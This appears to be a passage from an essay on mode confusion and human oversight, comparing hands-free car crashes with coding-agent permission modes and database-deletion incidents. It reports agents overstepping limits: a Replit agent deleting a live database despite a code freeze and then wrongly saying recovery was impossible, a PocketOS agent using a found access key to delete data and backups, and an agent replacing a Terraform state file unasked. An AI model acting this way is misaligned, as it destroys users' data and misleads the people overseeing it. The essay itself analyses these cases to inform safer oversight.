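*Adaptive automation*, a 2018 study in which control passed automatically between driver and car, uses the term "mode confusion" for the first two beliefs. A bar on the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but drivers busy changing a CD had difficulty telling whether the car had taken over. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested an interface that signalled the automation's limits through several senses. The interface improved mode awareness in a driving simulator, but the effect depended on the situation.

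### Two crashes in hands-free mode

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

Twice earlier in the trip, the system had switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. He did so within two seconds both times. He recalled no warning about the Honda. Investigators couldn't check whether the car had given one, because the module that should have stored that information recorded nothing about the crash.

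The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. Each alert meant he had been looking away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the screen that showed directions to a charging station, and at the road for at most one second. The monitoring software still rated him attentive, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart its five-second timer.

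Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in a Philadelphia work zone, and two people died. The Mach-E was going 72 mph where the limit was 45. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using a phone.

Both drivers failed to take over, but only the Philadelphia driver was clearly wrong to activate the system. The San Antonio driver was going about 5 mph over the limit on a road that Ford had approved for hands-free use. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation, and found both overreliance and misuse in the Philadelphia case. The NTSB also criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits and for allowing excessive speeds there.

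In each case, a driver just ahead had avoided the stationary vehicle. The San Antonio driver was controlling her speed manually because her car had no cruise control. The Philadelphia driver swerved in time but then lost control and hit the barriers. These cases show that an attentive driver could see the hazard, but two cases can't show that people react better without automation.

### How long the drivers had

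The two crashes also differ on the timing condition. A car braking hard, at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, needs about 270 feet to stop from 75 mph. The San Antonio driver could therefore have started braking as late as two and a half seconds before impact and still stopped in time, which left more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and react.

The Philadelphia driver had much less time. A curve and a crest limited the view to about 524 feet, or five seconds at 71 mph. After allowing for braking, the driver had less than three seconds left, compared with more than six at the speed limit.

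Ford's monitoring system waits five seconds before its first alert, so a driver who looked away just as the stopped cars came into view could have hit them before hearing an alert. The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of the road.

Experiments cited by the NTSB suggest why a quick glance up at the road may not help. In a simulator study of manual driving, people took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. In a laboratory study, people watching short driving clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

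Automation seems to slow drivers' responses even more. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a 2009 study in which people using automation reacted to critical events much more slowly than people driving by hand, although a sound told them to take over. It also describes evidence that people with Level 2 systems sometimes take up other tasks, as if the system didn't need constant supervision. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) reports that hands-off driving draws people's eyes away from the centre of the road and from places where danger may appear.

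None of this shows how often drivers fail to take over on ordinary trips, and crash reports can't supply that rate either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. The NTSB concluded that federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete. Successful takeovers are even less likely to be recorded, like the altitude corrections that pilots made before anyone noticed.

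### Permission settings as modes

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. A person gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent may take dozens of steps to finish it. Permission settings determine which steps need the person's approval. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several:

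- In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file.
- In plan mode, it proposes an approach and waits for the user to accept or reject it.
- In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each step and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.
- In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking.

An agent told to delete some old test files asks first in manual mode but deletes them without asking in bypass mode. Someone who types a careless instruction because they expect the agent to ask first, when it is in bypass mode, has made a mode error.

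Some mode changes are also indirect. If the classifier blocks three steps in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. People who had never chosen a setting had their next session start in a different mode, though Anthropic displayed a notice.

### Approving steps and stopping runs

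Approving a harmful step is an error of commission. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked users for approval by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe.

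An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

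Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and allowed 116. The testers had refused six of those 116 (5%), so adding human approval to auto mode would have stopped only six more dangerous commands. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

The results come from Anthropic, which was promoting the feature, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, agrees that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

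Changing the permission mode also changes which kind of error people can make. Out of 1,000 such dangerous commands, people approving by hand would let through about 864, all of them errors of commission. Auto mode would let through about 110 without asking anyone, so a person could only fail to notice them or fail to stop the run. All the human errors would then be omissions, but 87% fewer dangerous commands would run. The share of omissions can therefore rise even when safety improves greatly.

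People who stop approving each step can still watch and interrupt. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

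A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change from approving steps to active monitoring. This is plausible, but the table counts only the interruptions that happened, so it doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt runs that they should have. Some interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

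The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who waits 45 seconds for a result has a feedback loop closer to the typist's than to that of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, but this isn't true of a user who leaves during a long turn.

Neither of Anthropic's analyses measured the ratio of errors of commission to errors of omission. To measure it, a researcher would have to find the harmful steps in a sample of sessions, then record whether a person approved each one or let it pass while the agent was running.

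### A deleted course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of a person supervising an agent. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to move a website on the evening of 26 February 2026. The agent was working with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment. Terraform relies on a "state file", a record of what already exists.

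1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and began creating duplicates of everything.
2. He noticed an oddly long list of new equipment and stopped the agent.
3. He asked it to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
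5. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner. It seemed logical to him, so he let it continue.
6. At about 11 p.m., he checked the platform and found it down. The command had deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups.

The state file worked like a mode because it determined what "destroy" would do. The agent changed it without an explicit command, and the screen would have shown the same words with either file. Grigorev intervened in step 2 because a list looked strange, but he failed to intervene in step 5, when nothing looked strange.

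An analyst could also find errors of commission by Grigorev. He had put both projects in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised against it. He also gave the agent the archive without checking what the agent would do with it. He attributes the incident to relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

He discovered the loss quickly but could not correct it himself. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The main table of answers contained 1,943,200 rows. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself.

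### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the live system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

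Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze. The freeze Lemkin relied on was only stated in the conversation, so the agent could still change the database. One of his posts, quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*, suggests that he discovered the loss when he returned for a new session. If so, he had no chance to interrupt the deletion, and it makes little sense to say he failed to intervene.

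The agent then wrote that restoring the data was impossible. Posts reproduced by LatestLY show that Lemkin discovered the same day that this was false. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. There was still time to recover the data, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and developing a planning-only mode. Although the second remedy adds a mode to the product, it may reduce errors because users can choose a setting instead of relying on an instruction that the agent might not follow.

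### Previews, version control and checkpoints

One way programmers can gain time for recovery is to preview changes, so that they can detect an error while it is still harmless. Terraform can list everything a destroy command would delete before the command runs. Grigorev might have recognised his course platform in such a list, although a habit of approving everything would weaken this protection too.

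Version control keeps earlier versions of files, so a person can compare them and undo an edit weeks later, but it protects only what someone has saved to it. On Replit, rolling back to a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the whole project, restores the code but by default leaves the database unchanged. The user has to select the test database separately and restore the live one by another method, so a default rollback does not bring back deleted customer records.

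A deletion in April 2026 shows how much the recovery window can vary for the same action. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer and sent the command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

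Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a command sent directly took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to direct commands. Customers now have two days to notice a deletion, although the agent is as autonomous as before and the deletion just as fast. The table compares this with other actions, using the restore periods in Replit's *Data recovery*.

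| Action | Time in which the user can undo it |
|---|---|
| Editing a file saved in version control | As long as the history survives |
| Changing records in a live Replit database | 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan |
| Deleting a Railway database by direct command, before the change | None |
| The same deletion after the change | 48 hours |
| Sending an email to a customer | None |

Even 28 days can be too short. If an agent changes a formula so that invoices are slightly too low, the company may not find out for two months. Restoring an older copy of the data also loses more of what has been added since, because returning a live database to last week's state removes the orders customers have placed in the meantime.

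### How far the cockpit analogy holds

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, and a pilot can in principle learn what each one does. Analysts could list all 21 ways of entering the roll mode in an aircraft's guidance system. Nobody could list every command a coding agent might run, because an agent that can run any command may solve the same problem in different ways on different days. A user can tell from the agent's permission mode whether it will ask for permission, but not what it will do. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database while trying to fix something unrelated.

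Agents can also give better feedback than many autopilots because they describe their steps in words and stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But a plausible description can mislead, as happened in Grigorev's case.

Pausing an agent is usually much safer than pausing an aircraft, since a confused programmer can stop the run and spend an hour reading the changes. Most of an agent's actions are also reversible. Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible.

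Irreversible actions are a small share of all actions, but a larger share of runs may include one. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, so many runs would have none and a few would have several. Restoring a checkpoint can't recall a message or make leaked code secret again, so a person or a classifier has to catch such errors before the agent acts.
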